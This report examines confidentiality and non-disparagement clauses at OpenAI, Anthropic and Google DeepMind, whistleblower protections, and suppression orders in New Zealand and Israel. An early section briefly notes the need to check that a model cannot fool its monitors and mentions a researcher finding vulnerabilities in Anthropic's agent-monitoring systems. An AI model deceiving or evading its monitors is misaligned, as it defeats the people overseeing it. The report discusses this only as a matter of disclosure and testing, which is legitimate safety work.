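# Non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses at AI companies: can safety concerns still reach regulators and the public?

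## What the clauses say and which audiences they cut off

Companies that develop advanced AI, like most technology companies, ask their staff to sign promises about what they will say to outsiders. Under a confidentiality clause, often called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, a person promises not to disclose the company's non-public information. Under a non-disparagement clause, a person promises not to criticise the company. Both are private agreements that bind only the people who sign them, unlike the suppression orders that courts in some countries use to forbid publication. The clauses became a public issue for the AI industry in 2024, when news broke that OpenAI had made departing staff sign such promises or give up equity they had already earned. A researcher who leaves an AI company worried about the safety of its models has to work out whom they may tell and what they could lose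 by doing so.

### What only insiders know

Much of the evidence about a model's dangers stays inside the company that built it. A developer tests a model before release, for instance to see whether it will help someone make a weapon, and then decides how much of the result to publish. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with both the information and the expertise to identify its risks.

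The gap is wider for models that a company uses in its own research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to know about these models, including how long they run without a human steering them, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has checked that a model cannot fool the systems that monitor it. Rules in California and the European Union touch on internal use but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, do not specify which facts a developer must report. Outsiders can also find problems by testing a company's internal systems, but only if the company gives them access. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and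 found several new vulnerabilities.

Whistleblowing in other industries also depends largely on insiders. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) were employees of the organisation they reported. The sample is small and comes from lists of famous cases between 1978 and 2020, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, says 62 per cent of its own whistleblowers are insiders. One of the two clear outsiders in the sample was Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. An outsider can check whether the returns a fund shows its clients are plausible, but has much less evidence to examine when an AI model is unreleased.

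### Two different promises

Suppose a researcher leaves an AI company knowing that its newest model gave working advice on making a nerve agent in an internal test, and the company has not published the result. If she tells a reporter about the test, she breaks a confidentiality clause, because she learned the result at work and the public does not know it. She also thinks that the company releases models too fast and that its published safety policy is weak. Anyone could form that opinion by reading the company's website, so stating it discloses nothing confidential, but it can still break a non-disparagement clause. *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* (Shen, 2024) describes such a clause as one that stops a departing employee from ever saying anything negative.

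The confidentiality clause restricts statements according to where the information came from, and the non-disparagement clause according to how they reflect on the company. A former employee who tells a friend that the next model is very good has breached only the confidentiality clause, while one who calls the chief executive reckless based on his public interviews has breached only the non-disparagement clause. The nerve-agent story probably breaches both. The truth of a statement does not by itself excuse a breach of either clause, whereas a company that sues for defamation will generally lose if the statement was true.

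People use the term "NDA" loosely. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses it for non-disclosure, non-disparagement and related agreements alike. Journalists often do the same, so a story about an "NDA" may be about a promise not to criticise.

Confidentiality clauses also vary widely in scope. At their core, they protect trade secrets, which is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as the numerical weights that make up a trained model. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, explains that wrongfully disclosing a trade secret is already illegal under American state and federal law. The contract therefore matters most for information that is not a trade secret. The Signals Network (2021),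 a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, collected reporting on technology companies whose NDAs extend to personnel matters and to information that nobody inside had marked as confidential. Some of those agreements state that they never expire. A clause may also make the agreement itself confidential, so the signer cannot tell a colleague what she signed. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, told GAO about clauses that require the signer to notify the company of any contact with law enforcement. She can still talk to an investigator, but her employer has time to prepare for what she will say.

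### When people sign, and what they stand to lose

Most employees get a confidentiality clause in their hiring paperwork. They could refuse it and turn down the job, but LawAI observes that very few people seriously consider doing so at that moment. An employment contract can also include a non-disparagement promise that continues after the job ends. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported in November 2026 that existing contracts at Google DeepMind include such a promise.

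A second occasion is the grant of equity, meaning shares or similar rights to part of the company's value. Equity usually vests in stages, which means the employee earns a portion of the grant for each period she stays. The documents that govern a grant can carry their own conditions, including some that apply after she leaves.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, cite self-reported pay data for Anthropic that put an engineer's median total pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Over three years, that would come to between about $735,000 and $950,000 of equity, before any rise in the company's value. Until a company lists on a stock market, its staff often cannot sell their equity when they like and must wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises and sets the rules for.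 Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, regard this control as an unusual source of leverage over AI company staff. A company might be able to hurt a former employee without confiscating her equity, by keeping her out of the next sale.

The third occasion is departure. Companies often offer severance pay to laid-off employees who sign an agreement, and Fortune (2023) summed up the traditional bargain as a couple of months' pay for saying nothing critical. For executives, the trade can be explicit. Mondaq's *Negotiating an Executive Severance Package in the Shadow of a Whistleblower Claim* treats the employer's wish to buy a period of silence as leverage for the departing executive. The agreement is usually a general release, in which the employee gives up legal claims against the employer, such as claims for unpaid wages or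 unfair dismissal. It often includes other promises, such as non-disparagement.

Ifeoma Ozoma, who blew the whistle on Pinterest, advises departing employees in The Signals Network's guide not to sign if they get no compensation or benefits on the way out. This rule works well for severance, where the company is offering new money, but badly when the company uses an employee's vested equity as leverage, because she is then agreeing to stay silent to keep something she had already earned.

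Any of these documents may contain an arbitration clause, which commits both sides to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The employee normally signs it long before any dispute arises. Sayidali and colleagues write that companies use such clauses to keep disputes out of view. An arbitrator can find a non-disparagement clause unenforceable without other people who signed the same wording ever hearing about it.

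### Four audiences

In everyday speech, whistleblowing means bringing information about illegal or unethical conduct to the authorities or the press. The law protects only some of these reports, depending on their content, their recipient and whether the speaker reasonably believes they are true. A report that meets all three conditions is called a protected disclosure. A memo about a dangerous test result might be protected when someone sends it to a government agency but not when the same person sends it to a newspaper.

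Managers (here including the board and any internal safety committee) are the easiest audience to reach. The kind of NDA LawAI describes prohibits sharing information outside the company, so an internal report does not normally breach it. But the researcher may have to complain to the people whose decision she is complaining about.

A broadly worded confidentiality clause can also appear to forbid reports to regulators, law enforcement and legislators, but whistleblower law overrides contracts most strongly for these reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state's governor, gives a company's board and a designated government body as examples of where a disclosure might go. A footnote calls the question of how whistleblower protection interacts with non-disclosure agreements essential but sets it aside.

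Outside safety groups test models, review companies' safety practices or campaign about them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that even when a company has invited external reviewers in, employees with confidentiality agreements may fear that sharing information with them would be a breach of contract. It recommends that management explain exactly what the agreements cover. An employee who approaches a group on her own initiative has no such explanation to rely on.

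The last audience is the press and the public, and it is the one that non-disparagement clauses most obviously target.

Legal protection is usually narrower for disclosures to the media or the public than for disclosures inside the company or to officials. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators introduced in May 2025, follows this pattern. Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, read its protection for reports of danger as covering disclosures inside the company or to appropriate officials, but probably not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Gitau and colleagues object that this forces an employee to choose between staying within official channels that may already have failed and going public and losing all protection.

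LawAI gives a serious reason for drawing the line there. If the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights and research secrets by hiring the right employee. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it. Reporting in confidence to a government office mostly avoids both problems. But the need to protect secrets doesn't justify a ban on criticism based on public facts. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who disclose information, so a researcher who only calls a published policy feeble may fall outside them because she reveals no secret.

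The narrowing also works against whistleblowers' tendency to move from internal to external audiences. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83 per cent of the final ones went outside. "Outside" includes regulators as well as journalists, so the figures don't show how many people eventually went to the press. But they fit other research in which whistleblowers turn to more independent recipients over time.

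### Protecting a job and defeating a clause

Two kinds of legal rule can help the speaker in different ways. An anti-retaliation rule forbids an employer to punish someone for a protected disclosure, for example by dismissal, demotion or harassment. Dismissal may also threaten the right of an employee on a work visa to stay in the country. An employee who is punished can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may win compensation or get her job back.

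An anti-waiver rule makes a contract term void or unlawful to the extent that the term gives up the right to make a protected disclosure. LawAI distinguishes a milder version, which makes such terms unenforceable, from a stronger one, which penalises companies for using them. Without either, LawAI warns, a fairly standard NDA could weaken a whistleblower law even if the company never meant it to. American courts start from freedom of contract, the principle that competent adults may sign away most of their rights. They sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but a person deciding whether to speak can't easily predict when they will.

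Whether the anti-retaliation rule or the anti-waiver rule matters more depends on whether the speaker still works at the company. Most of the insiders in Beri and Baker's sample reported while they still had the job, and anti-retaliation rules fit that situation well. Someone who has left has no job there to lose, though her former employer might still blacklist her with other companies, and some anti-retaliation rules do cover former staff. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the text of the AI bills before Congress leaves unclear whether their rules would stop a company from taking back her equity. Her main risk is a claim that she broke a contract, plus any financial penalty the contract sets for a breach. Her main defence is therefore the anti-waiver rule, which covers only protected disclosures. The rule may override the clause if she took the nerve-agent result to a regulator, but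 if she took it to a reporter, the clause will usually still stand, and she has to hope that the company won't enforce it or that a judge or an arbitrator will refuse to.

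## The agreements used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's exit agreement is the best documented of these agreements because former employees leaked it. In May 2024 several people who worked on safety left the company, including Jan Leike, who led a team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. Outsiders wondered whether OpenAI had built something alarming, but hardly any former employees would talk. Piper (2024) reported one reason on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. OpenAI was making departing staff promise not to criticise it for the rest of their lives. Five days later a second report in Vox, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, described how the company got people to sign.

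### OpenAI's exit papers, step by step

Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as profit participation units, which are rights to a share of the company's future profits. Staff treated them much like shares. According to Business Insider, people who join start-ups usually accept a lower starting salary for the chance that their equity will be worth millions later.

But according to a separation letter reported by Vox, anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. A new employee who read a condition like that would probably not have worried about it, because releases of claims are routine and the phrase doesn't mention criticism.

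The release that OpenAI gave departing employees went much further. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces its main terms. The employee promises not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party, in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Defamation was already unlawful, but "disparaging" and "derogatory" extend the promise to lawful statements, with no exception for true ones. Read literally, "any third party" includes regulators as well as reporters.

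Another term makes an employee who breaks the non-disparagement or confidentiality promise liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. If a former researcher's article scared off an investor, OpenAI could in theory claim more than she owned. According to the passage of Piper's article that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, a former employee could also lose all her vested equity by refusing to sign, or by signing and then breaking the promise.

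The employee also promised to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever", and Piper reported that even acknowledging its existence was a breach. Departing employees therefore couldn't learn how former colleagues had handled the agreement unless those colleagues broke their own. Many current employees did not know what they would be asked to sign when they left. Outsiders could take a former researcher's silence as a sign that she had no serious complaints.

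People who read the terms disagree about how far they reached. The Canaries post at first treated a promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and others as a ban on almost anything that might harm the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it was only meant to stop people from stealing business relationships, and the post now carries a note to that effect. His reading is plausible, since the sentence is about relationships, but it doesn't narrow the ban on disparagement. One former employee who had signed commented on the post that they had assumed that ban couldn't cover true and reasonable criticism, because suing over it would be absurd. OpenAI might not sue over such criticism, but the wording doesn't guarantee that.

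### Deadlines and the threat to block a sale

The letter gave people 60 days to sign a release, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days. In that week, a person who had just left a job had to read a long and complex contract, find a lawyer, and decide whether to risk what might be millions of dollars. The short deadline added to the pressure, because a lawyer would normally start by advising them to take more time.

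Most former employees gave in, but one declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer. According to his account in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, which quotes both Vox reports, the company then stopped telling him it could cancel his equity and told him instead that it could prevent him from selling it. Staff could usually sell their units only in OpenAI's own tender offers, so anyone excluded from those might never be able to turn their equity into cash.

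A threat to keep a former employee from selling his units is harder to fight than a threat to cancel them. To cancel units, OpenAI would have to openly confiscate property, which would invite an obvious lawsuit and terrible press. Leaving his name off the list for the next sale takes nothing away from him, and the company can give some other reason for it. He might wait a year or more before finding out whether OpenAI meant what it had told him.

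People who signed can argue that the agreement doesn't bind them. A promise normally binds only if the other side gives something in return, and Vox pointed out that all OpenAI gave was equity the employee already had. OpenAI could answer that the release had been a condition of the units from the beginning, so nobody ever owned them outright. But that condition was a release of claims, and the document employees received also included a lifelong ban on criticism. The former employee who had assumed a narrow reading later understood from legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. No court appears to have decided the question, and someone with seven days to sign could hardly have relied on winning it.

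AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), an excerpt from the second Vox report, describes OpenAI's threat to vested equity as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called it "egregious and unusual".

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, did not sign. His vested equity was worth nearly $2 million. In a comment on LessWrong, he estimated that it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, though he said it was unclear how to value the equity. If both figures are right, losing it would have left the family with about $350,000 at most.

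If he had signed, he would have kept the units and waited for a chance to sell them, but he would have had to stay silent about OpenAI's faults and about the promise itself. He refused, expecting to lose the units when the 60 days ran out.

The confidentiality agreement Kokotajlo signed when he joined still bound him after he refused to sign the exit papers, so he could not have published, for example, an unreleased test result. By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million to keep the right to express opinions and to criticise the company using public facts.

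Non-disparagement clauses matter for criticism based on public information and for opinions that rest on inside knowledge without revealing it. A former employee commenting on the Canaries post concluded that they matter only for the first, which is nearly right. Kokotajlo, for example, said he had left OpenAI because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. His statement reveals no secret but is still worth hearing because he had worked there, and OpenAI's clause would have forbidden it.

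In June 2024 Kokotajlo joined a group of current and former AI company staff who went to the press. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes the New York Times account, in which the group objected to the non-disparagement agreements and Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing to be the first there". That accusation would clearly have breached the promise he had declined to make.

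OpenAI had by then announced that nobody would lose vested equity for refusing to sign, so according to the company he kept his units, but it had not announced this when he made his decision. His case shows that a person could refuse, but it is poor evidence of how people usually responded. Of the handful of people the Canaries post lists as free of the agreement, he is the only one it clearly describes as having been offered the agreement and refusing it. The others either refused or never got the offer.

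Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed. The Canaries post estimates that more than 500 may have, but that number comes from an incomplete list of former staff, not from signed copies. The list included several people who had moved into AI policy or safety testing, some of them at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. The post argues that the public can't fully trust an evaluator who is legally barred from criticising one of the companies being evaluated. One commenter replied that officials in those jobs already avoid attacking companies so they don't look partisan, and that the agreement probably made little difference to their official work. That may usually be true, but it is less reassuring if one of them finds a serious problem at OpenAI and needs to say so in public.

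The post's title refers to warrant canaries, statements some internet companies used to publish saying that no government had ever secretly ordered them to hand over customer data. If such an order came, the company could delete the statement, and readers could infer why. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. To get round the secrecy of the OpenAI agreement, the post asked former staff who were free of it to say so publicly, so that silence from the rest would be stronger evidence that they were still bound. The method depends on enough people speaking, and at the time of the post only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them.

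### What Sam Altman knew

On 18 May, the day after Piper's first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it. He said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI.

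The leaked documents made Altman's denial harder to believe. Business Insider reports that he signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity. Vox describes those papers as giving the company near-arbitrary power to claw back former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know about the clawback terms.

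Altman may not have read the papers he signed, since chief executives sign a great many documents. His signature was also on the papers that set up the holding company, while his statement was about the exit papers. He could have known that OpenAI had the power to take back equity without knowing that its staff were using that power to make people sign a ban on criticism. But OpenAI had written the power into the company that held its staff's equity, so the clawback wasn't just a stray line in a human resources form.

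The evidence about Jason Kwon, then the chief strategy officer, is more direct. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision had existed since 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. His signature was on the separation letter under which departing employees would lose their units if they didn't sign within 60 days. He may have signed a template without thinking about it, but the condition was written in plain language, and departing employees had good reason to believe it.

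The date fits the memory of a former employee who was at OpenAI in 2017, when it was purely a non-profit. This person signed a non-disparagement agreement on leaving but had no equity, so the agreement contained no threat to take any. OpenAI was therefore asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements before it had any equity to threaten to take away.

Altman's claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity may well be true, but the threat could still have done harm, because the company had no need to carry it out if almost everyone signed. After the second Vox report, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and began releasing former staff from it. That July, a group of whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's agreements.

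### Anthropic's severance agreements

An accusation of similar behaviour at Anthropic drew attention because people who had left OpenAI founded the company and it presents itself as the more safety-minded of the two. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the forum that he was confident Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. He based this on private information that he could not share. He said he knew of no threat to anyone's vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

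Anthropic confirmed much of this anonymously sourced account. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum that the company had put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements by default, and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements were unclear on this point. He promised that the company would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns.

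The amounts paid and the number of people who signed are not public. Anthropic's terms differed from OpenAI's in that a person who turned them down gave up a severance payment but kept the equity she had earned. Someone in Kokotajlo's position would not have had to risk most of the family's wealth. Anthropic's clause is also legally stronger, because the company offered the payment in return for the promise.

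The distinction matters less to outsiders trying to judge Anthropic, because a former employee who took severance and promised to keep quiet about it looks the same as one who left without complaints. Habryka was right about that, at least for agreements that people believed they couldn't mention. Severance terms apply to fewer people, though, because researchers who resign often get no severance, and those who resign in protest are the most likely to have criticisms.

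### Google DeepMind's clause for life

Google DeepMind's clause takes effect much earlier, when a person joins the company. On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that staff at the company's British offices were protesting against a non-disparagement clause in their employment contracts. The Post had read one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared the company's reaction. According to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a detailed Polish account of the report, the clause still applied after an employee left and had no end date. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many staff had accepted the clause as a condition of getting the job.

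The protest began when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned over Google's military work. She formally left on 20 October. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that she was one of two DeepMind researchers who resigned that month for this reason. She objected to Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, and to an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. She then voiced these objections publicly, despite the clause. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but that a lawsuit from Google was a different kind of risk.

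A confidentiality clause would barely have restrained Liguori. Her work on making electricity grids more efficient was unrelated to the military contracts, and newspapers had been covering both contracts before she resigned. Her main complaint was that Google should not be doing military work, which she could say without revealing anything confidential. The non-disparagement clause was therefore the main contractual obstacle.

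Her colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some criticised the clause openly and others posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that nobody has disclosed how many employees the lifetime clause covers. The size of the discussion suggests that the clause appeared in more than a few contracts, but it isn't enough to estimate how many.

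In response, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently removed the post-employment ban from contracts for new staff. The company also said it had always encouraged "open dialogue" about safety and pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns.

Google left the existing contracts as they were, so Breese is too generous to the company in presenting the executive's message as a climbdown. Staff want the wording deleted, and as Spider's Web observes, an employer's assurance that it won't use a term is different from deleting it. One employee told the Post, in a remark The A.V. Club also quotes, that if the clause is unenforceable "then the reason is to basically intimidate people". For new staff, by these accounts, Google removed only the part that extended the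 ban beyond the end of the job, so they still can't criticise the company publicly while they work there.

A DeepMind researcher can tell an audience that advanced AI might be very dangerous without criticising Google, so the clause is narrower than the ban on public warnings about AI that headlines described. She gets into trouble if she says that Google is handling the danger badly or that one of its models is unsafe. Those warnings are more useful because they show the public and regulators where to look. If she isn't sure where a general warning becomes criticism of her employer, the cautious choice is to give neither kind of warning.

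Spider's Web rightly notes that an employee who criticises a company isn't necessarily right. Staff can misjudge a risk or know only part of the story. But Google can answer such criticism in public, and it has far more information than the critic. A clause that forbids all criticism blocks accurate criticism as well as mistaken criticism.

### How the three compare

| | OpenAI, until May 2024 | Anthropic, until mid-2024 | Google DeepMind, British staff |
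|---|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving | On leaving with severance; at hiring in some countries outside the US | At hiring |
| What they risked by refusing | Vested equity, or the chance to sell it | The severance payment, or the job offer | The job offer |
| How long the promise lasted | For life | For life, according to Habryka | No end date |
| Whether the promise was secret | Yes | Unclear in some agreements | No secrecy term reported |
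| Main evidence | Leaked documents | An allegation and the company's reply | One contract that the Post read, and staff accounts |

OpenAI put by far the most pressure on people to sign. A job applicant who dislikes Google's terms can look for work elsewhere, and a departing Anthropic employee could turn down the severance. A departing OpenAI employee who refused to sign risked losing several years of pay they had already earned.

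Signing at hiring has a different drawback, because the employee makes the promise before she knows of anything she might want to criticise. A person leaving OpenAI at least knew which opinions she was agreeing not to express. Liguori says she knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined DeepMind in May 2023. At that time, Google's published AI principles still ruled out work on weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. Google dropped those commitments in 2025 and signed the Pentagon agreement the following year. Her contract therefore required her to stay silent about decisions that the company had not yet made and that contradicted its published principles when she signed.

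Now that DeepMind's clause is public, a journalist who hears no criticism from its former British researchers can consider that a contract may be the reason. Until May 2024, nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for its former staff, because its terms were secret. The secrecy term may therefore have damaged public understanding as much as the ban on criticism did.

There is little evidence about other developers. The best-known case at Meta involves Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause in 2017. Meta took her to arbitration in 2025 over her memoir about the company. She did not build AI models, so her agreement shows that Meta has used and enforced such clauses, but not what its AI researchers sign today. No comparable documents from Meta's AI teams or from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appear to be public. Their contracts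 may be milder, or they may not have leaked yet. OpenAI had been asking departing staff for lifelong silence since at least 2017, and the public did not find out for about seven years.

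## How courts order silence in New Zealand and Israel

Judges in New Zealand and Israel can forbid anyone in the country from publishing a fact, including people who never signed a confidentiality agreement. American courts almost never ban speech before it is published. A whistleblower is most likely to face such an order when a leak leads to a criminal case. Anat Kamm copied army documents during her Israeli military service and gave them to a journalist. For months, a court order stopped Israeli newspapers from reporting that she was under house arrest.

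New Zealand's orders mostly suppress the name of a person facing a criminal charge, who normally has to request the order and justify it. In Israel, the police often request the order, sometimes before anyone else knows there is a case, and it may cover every detail of an investigation.

### Name suppression in New Zealand

Under the Criminal Procedure Act 2011, the press may name a defendant unless an order or an automatic rule forbids it. A defendant who wants name suppression must satisfy the judge that publication would probably cause one of the harms the Act lists. The judge then weighs that harm against the public interest in open courts, and can still refuse.

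Defendants most commonly argue that publication would cause "extreme hardship", according to 1News' *Why people get name suppression in NZ* (2022). The hardship can fall on the defendant or on "any person connected with that person" (quoted in *Fagan v Serious Fraud Office*), such as a child. Other grounds include casting suspicion on someone else, prejudicing a fair trial, endangering someone's safety, and harming a police investigation or national security.

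The courts read "extreme" hardship strictly. The Law Association, a lawyers' body, explains that the hardship must go beyond the suffering and embarrassment that publicity normally brings. Keating, a defendant, argued that publicity would make it hard for him to find work and would hurt his partner and children. A District Court judge decided that this did not meet the test, and the High Court of New Zealand agreed. Witnesses and victims face a lower test of "undue" hardship, but they can fail it too. The District Court of New Zealand (2023) found that a witness who had immunity from prosecution and wanted anonymity would suffer no more hardship than the circumstances warranted.

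Many New Zealanders suspect that the rich and famous get name suppression easily. After such complaints about sports stars, Parliament raised the test for defendants from "undue" to "extreme" hardship in 2011 and specified in the Act that being well known does not in itself make the hardship extreme. Money may still help, because a defendant who can afford appeals may stay anonymous during them. Sir James Wallace, a wealthy businessman, was convicted in 2021. In the New Zealand Court of Appeal's *Wallace v R* (2023), his lawyers were still arguing that publication would cause him extreme hardship and might prejudice a retrial.

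The system still produces decisions that look bad to outsiders. In *Appalling name supression decision*, Farrar (2026) complained that a criminal defence lawyer who had beaten his own son and held up the case for four years still got permanent name suppression. The blog post does not give the judge's grounds. The judge may have wanted to protect the son, since naming a father usually identifies his child.

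### Interim orders, automatic rules and objections

At a first court appearance, a defendant seeking interim name suppression needs only an arguable case for one of the grounds. That order lasts until the next appearance, when the judge must apply the full test. Later interim orders can run until trial or sentencing. The District Court of New Zealand (2023) considered requests from two people charged over the theft of about 2,000 items of clothing from a fashion designer. One wanted anonymity until his sentencing, to protect his rehabilitation, and the other until her trial, to protect her business. A judge can also make an order permanent, even after a guilty plea. *Why the High Court gave terrorist permanent name suppression* (Dierick, 2023) describes such an order for a man who had admitted threatening an attack.

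The Act automatically gives anonymity to complainants in sexual cases and, according to Community Law, a free legal service, to complainants and witnesses under 18. In incest cases it also protects the defendant's identity, because his name would identify the complainant. Some people protected by suppression would rather speak openly. In August 2026, O'Brien (2026) announced in *NZ Law* that she had asked a court to lift the suppression of her own identity in a case about harmful online messages.

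A judge may ban reporting of particular evidence or legal argument, as well as names. One judgment of the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2024) opens with a list of orders, including a ban on mentioning mental health issues beyond those described in the public version.

LawFuel's *Bar Association says current name suppression laws allow for balancing important rights* says that the media may ask to be heard on any name suppression application, often do so in significant cases, and can appeal a bad decision. The news publisher Fairfax challenged name suppression for a man called Ismail, who had worked at the Malaysian High Commission. The ruling, in Scoop's *Judgment*, says that hiding his name would probably throw suspicion on his colleagues and would do little for the victim, whose identity the automatic rule already protected.

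Breaking a suppression order is a crime. A person who does it knowingly or recklessly faces up to six months in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to NZ$100,000. Someone who publishes a suppressed name by mistake can still get a smaller fine.

### How often New Zealand's judges agree

In the year to June 2025, 1,815 people received name suppression on criminal charges, according to Ministry of Justice data in Figure.NZ's *People granted name suppression for criminal charges in New Zealand*. Of these, 1,430 had only an interim order, which is temporary. The number with only interim orders has grown by half since 2021, while the number with a final order fell from 427 to 385.

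Sexual offences account for 666 of the 1,815 people in Figure.NZ's breakdown by offence, and homicide for 111. Many of the orders in sexual cases probably protect the complainant as much as the defendant. Figure.NZ's *Charges with final or interim name suppression granted in New Zealand* gives the best statistical argument for the system. Of about 9,900 charges with suppression that ended that year, 4,737 were not proved. One defendant may face many charges, so this doesn't mean half the people were innocent. But without suppression, the press could have linked many names to unproved accusations in stories that would have stayed online.

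Name suppression fell after the tougher 2011 test, but the local habits of two courts seem to have mattered more than the wording of the Act. The Otago Daily Times' *Fewer Kiwis receiving name suppression* reported that the number of people with permanent suppression halved, from 640 in 2011 to 317 in 2015. But two courts, New Plymouth and Hawera, had made 42.5 per cent of the 2011 orders, and the Rotorua Daily Post attributed most of the fall to them. From 2012 to 2015 the national figure fell by only 22 per cent.

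The main recent proposal for reform is the Victims of Sexual Violence (Strengthening Legal Protections) Legislation Bill, which Parliament took up in 2025. It would allow an adult convicted of a sexual offence to get permanent suppression only if the victim agreed. Judges considering permanent suppression already have to take the victim's views into account.

### The Grace Millane case

In December 2018 Auckland police charged a man with murdering Grace Millane, a British backpacker. A judge refused him interim name suppression, but his lawyer said he would appeal, which automatically kept the name secret for another 20 working days. New Zealand's news organisations complied. British newspapers, which had little to fear from a New Zealand court, named him on websites that anyone in Auckland could open. Google then included his name in an automated email to New Zealanders who had signed up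 for local search trends.

Andrew Little, then the justice minister, criticised Google, and in 2019 the company stopped sending those emails in New Zealand. The penalties fell on people in New Zealand, including Leo Molloy, an Auckland bar owner who had posted the name online. In 2021 a court fined him NZ$15,000 and sentenced him to 350 hours of community work.

The suppression lasted until December 2020, more than a year after a jury convicted the man, Jesse Kempson. He faced separate trials for attacks on two other women, and publicity about the murder might have prejudiced those trials. Anyone who wanted his name could have found it within a minute. The order may still have done some good, since people are less likely to learn a name if they have to look for it than if they hear it on the evening news.

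### What Israeli law allows

Israeli courts are also open by default, and section 70 of the Courts Law of 1984 contains the main exceptions. A judge may ban reporting about a hearing to protect someone's safety or privacy. A judge may also ban publication that could harm an investigation, which is the usual basis for a blanket gag order. In 2002 the Knesset extended this power from a suspect's name and other identifying details to any detail of the investigation.

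Judges had been issuing sweeping orders long before that. *The State vs the Press* (Landau, 2016), a history of Israeli gag orders by an editor at the newspaper Haaretz, describes a 1986 ban on reporting that schoolchildren had stolen from a military base. The radio had already broadcast the story, and the law already protected the children's identities. The same year, a judge threw out charges against three journalists who had broken a sweeping order in another case, because she thought the law gave courts no power to issue such orders.

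A separate provision normally bars the press from naming suspects for the first 48 hours after questioning, or until the end of the first court hearing if that comes sooner. The Knesset's *מסמך הכנה* (2014), a note by parliamentary lawyers, explains that legislators worried about people whose names stayed attached to an accusation after they were cleared. Once the ban ends, the suspect has to persuade a judge that publication could cause "serious harm" and that preventing it matters more than the public interest. Such an order expires when prosecutors file an indictment, unless the court decides otherwise.

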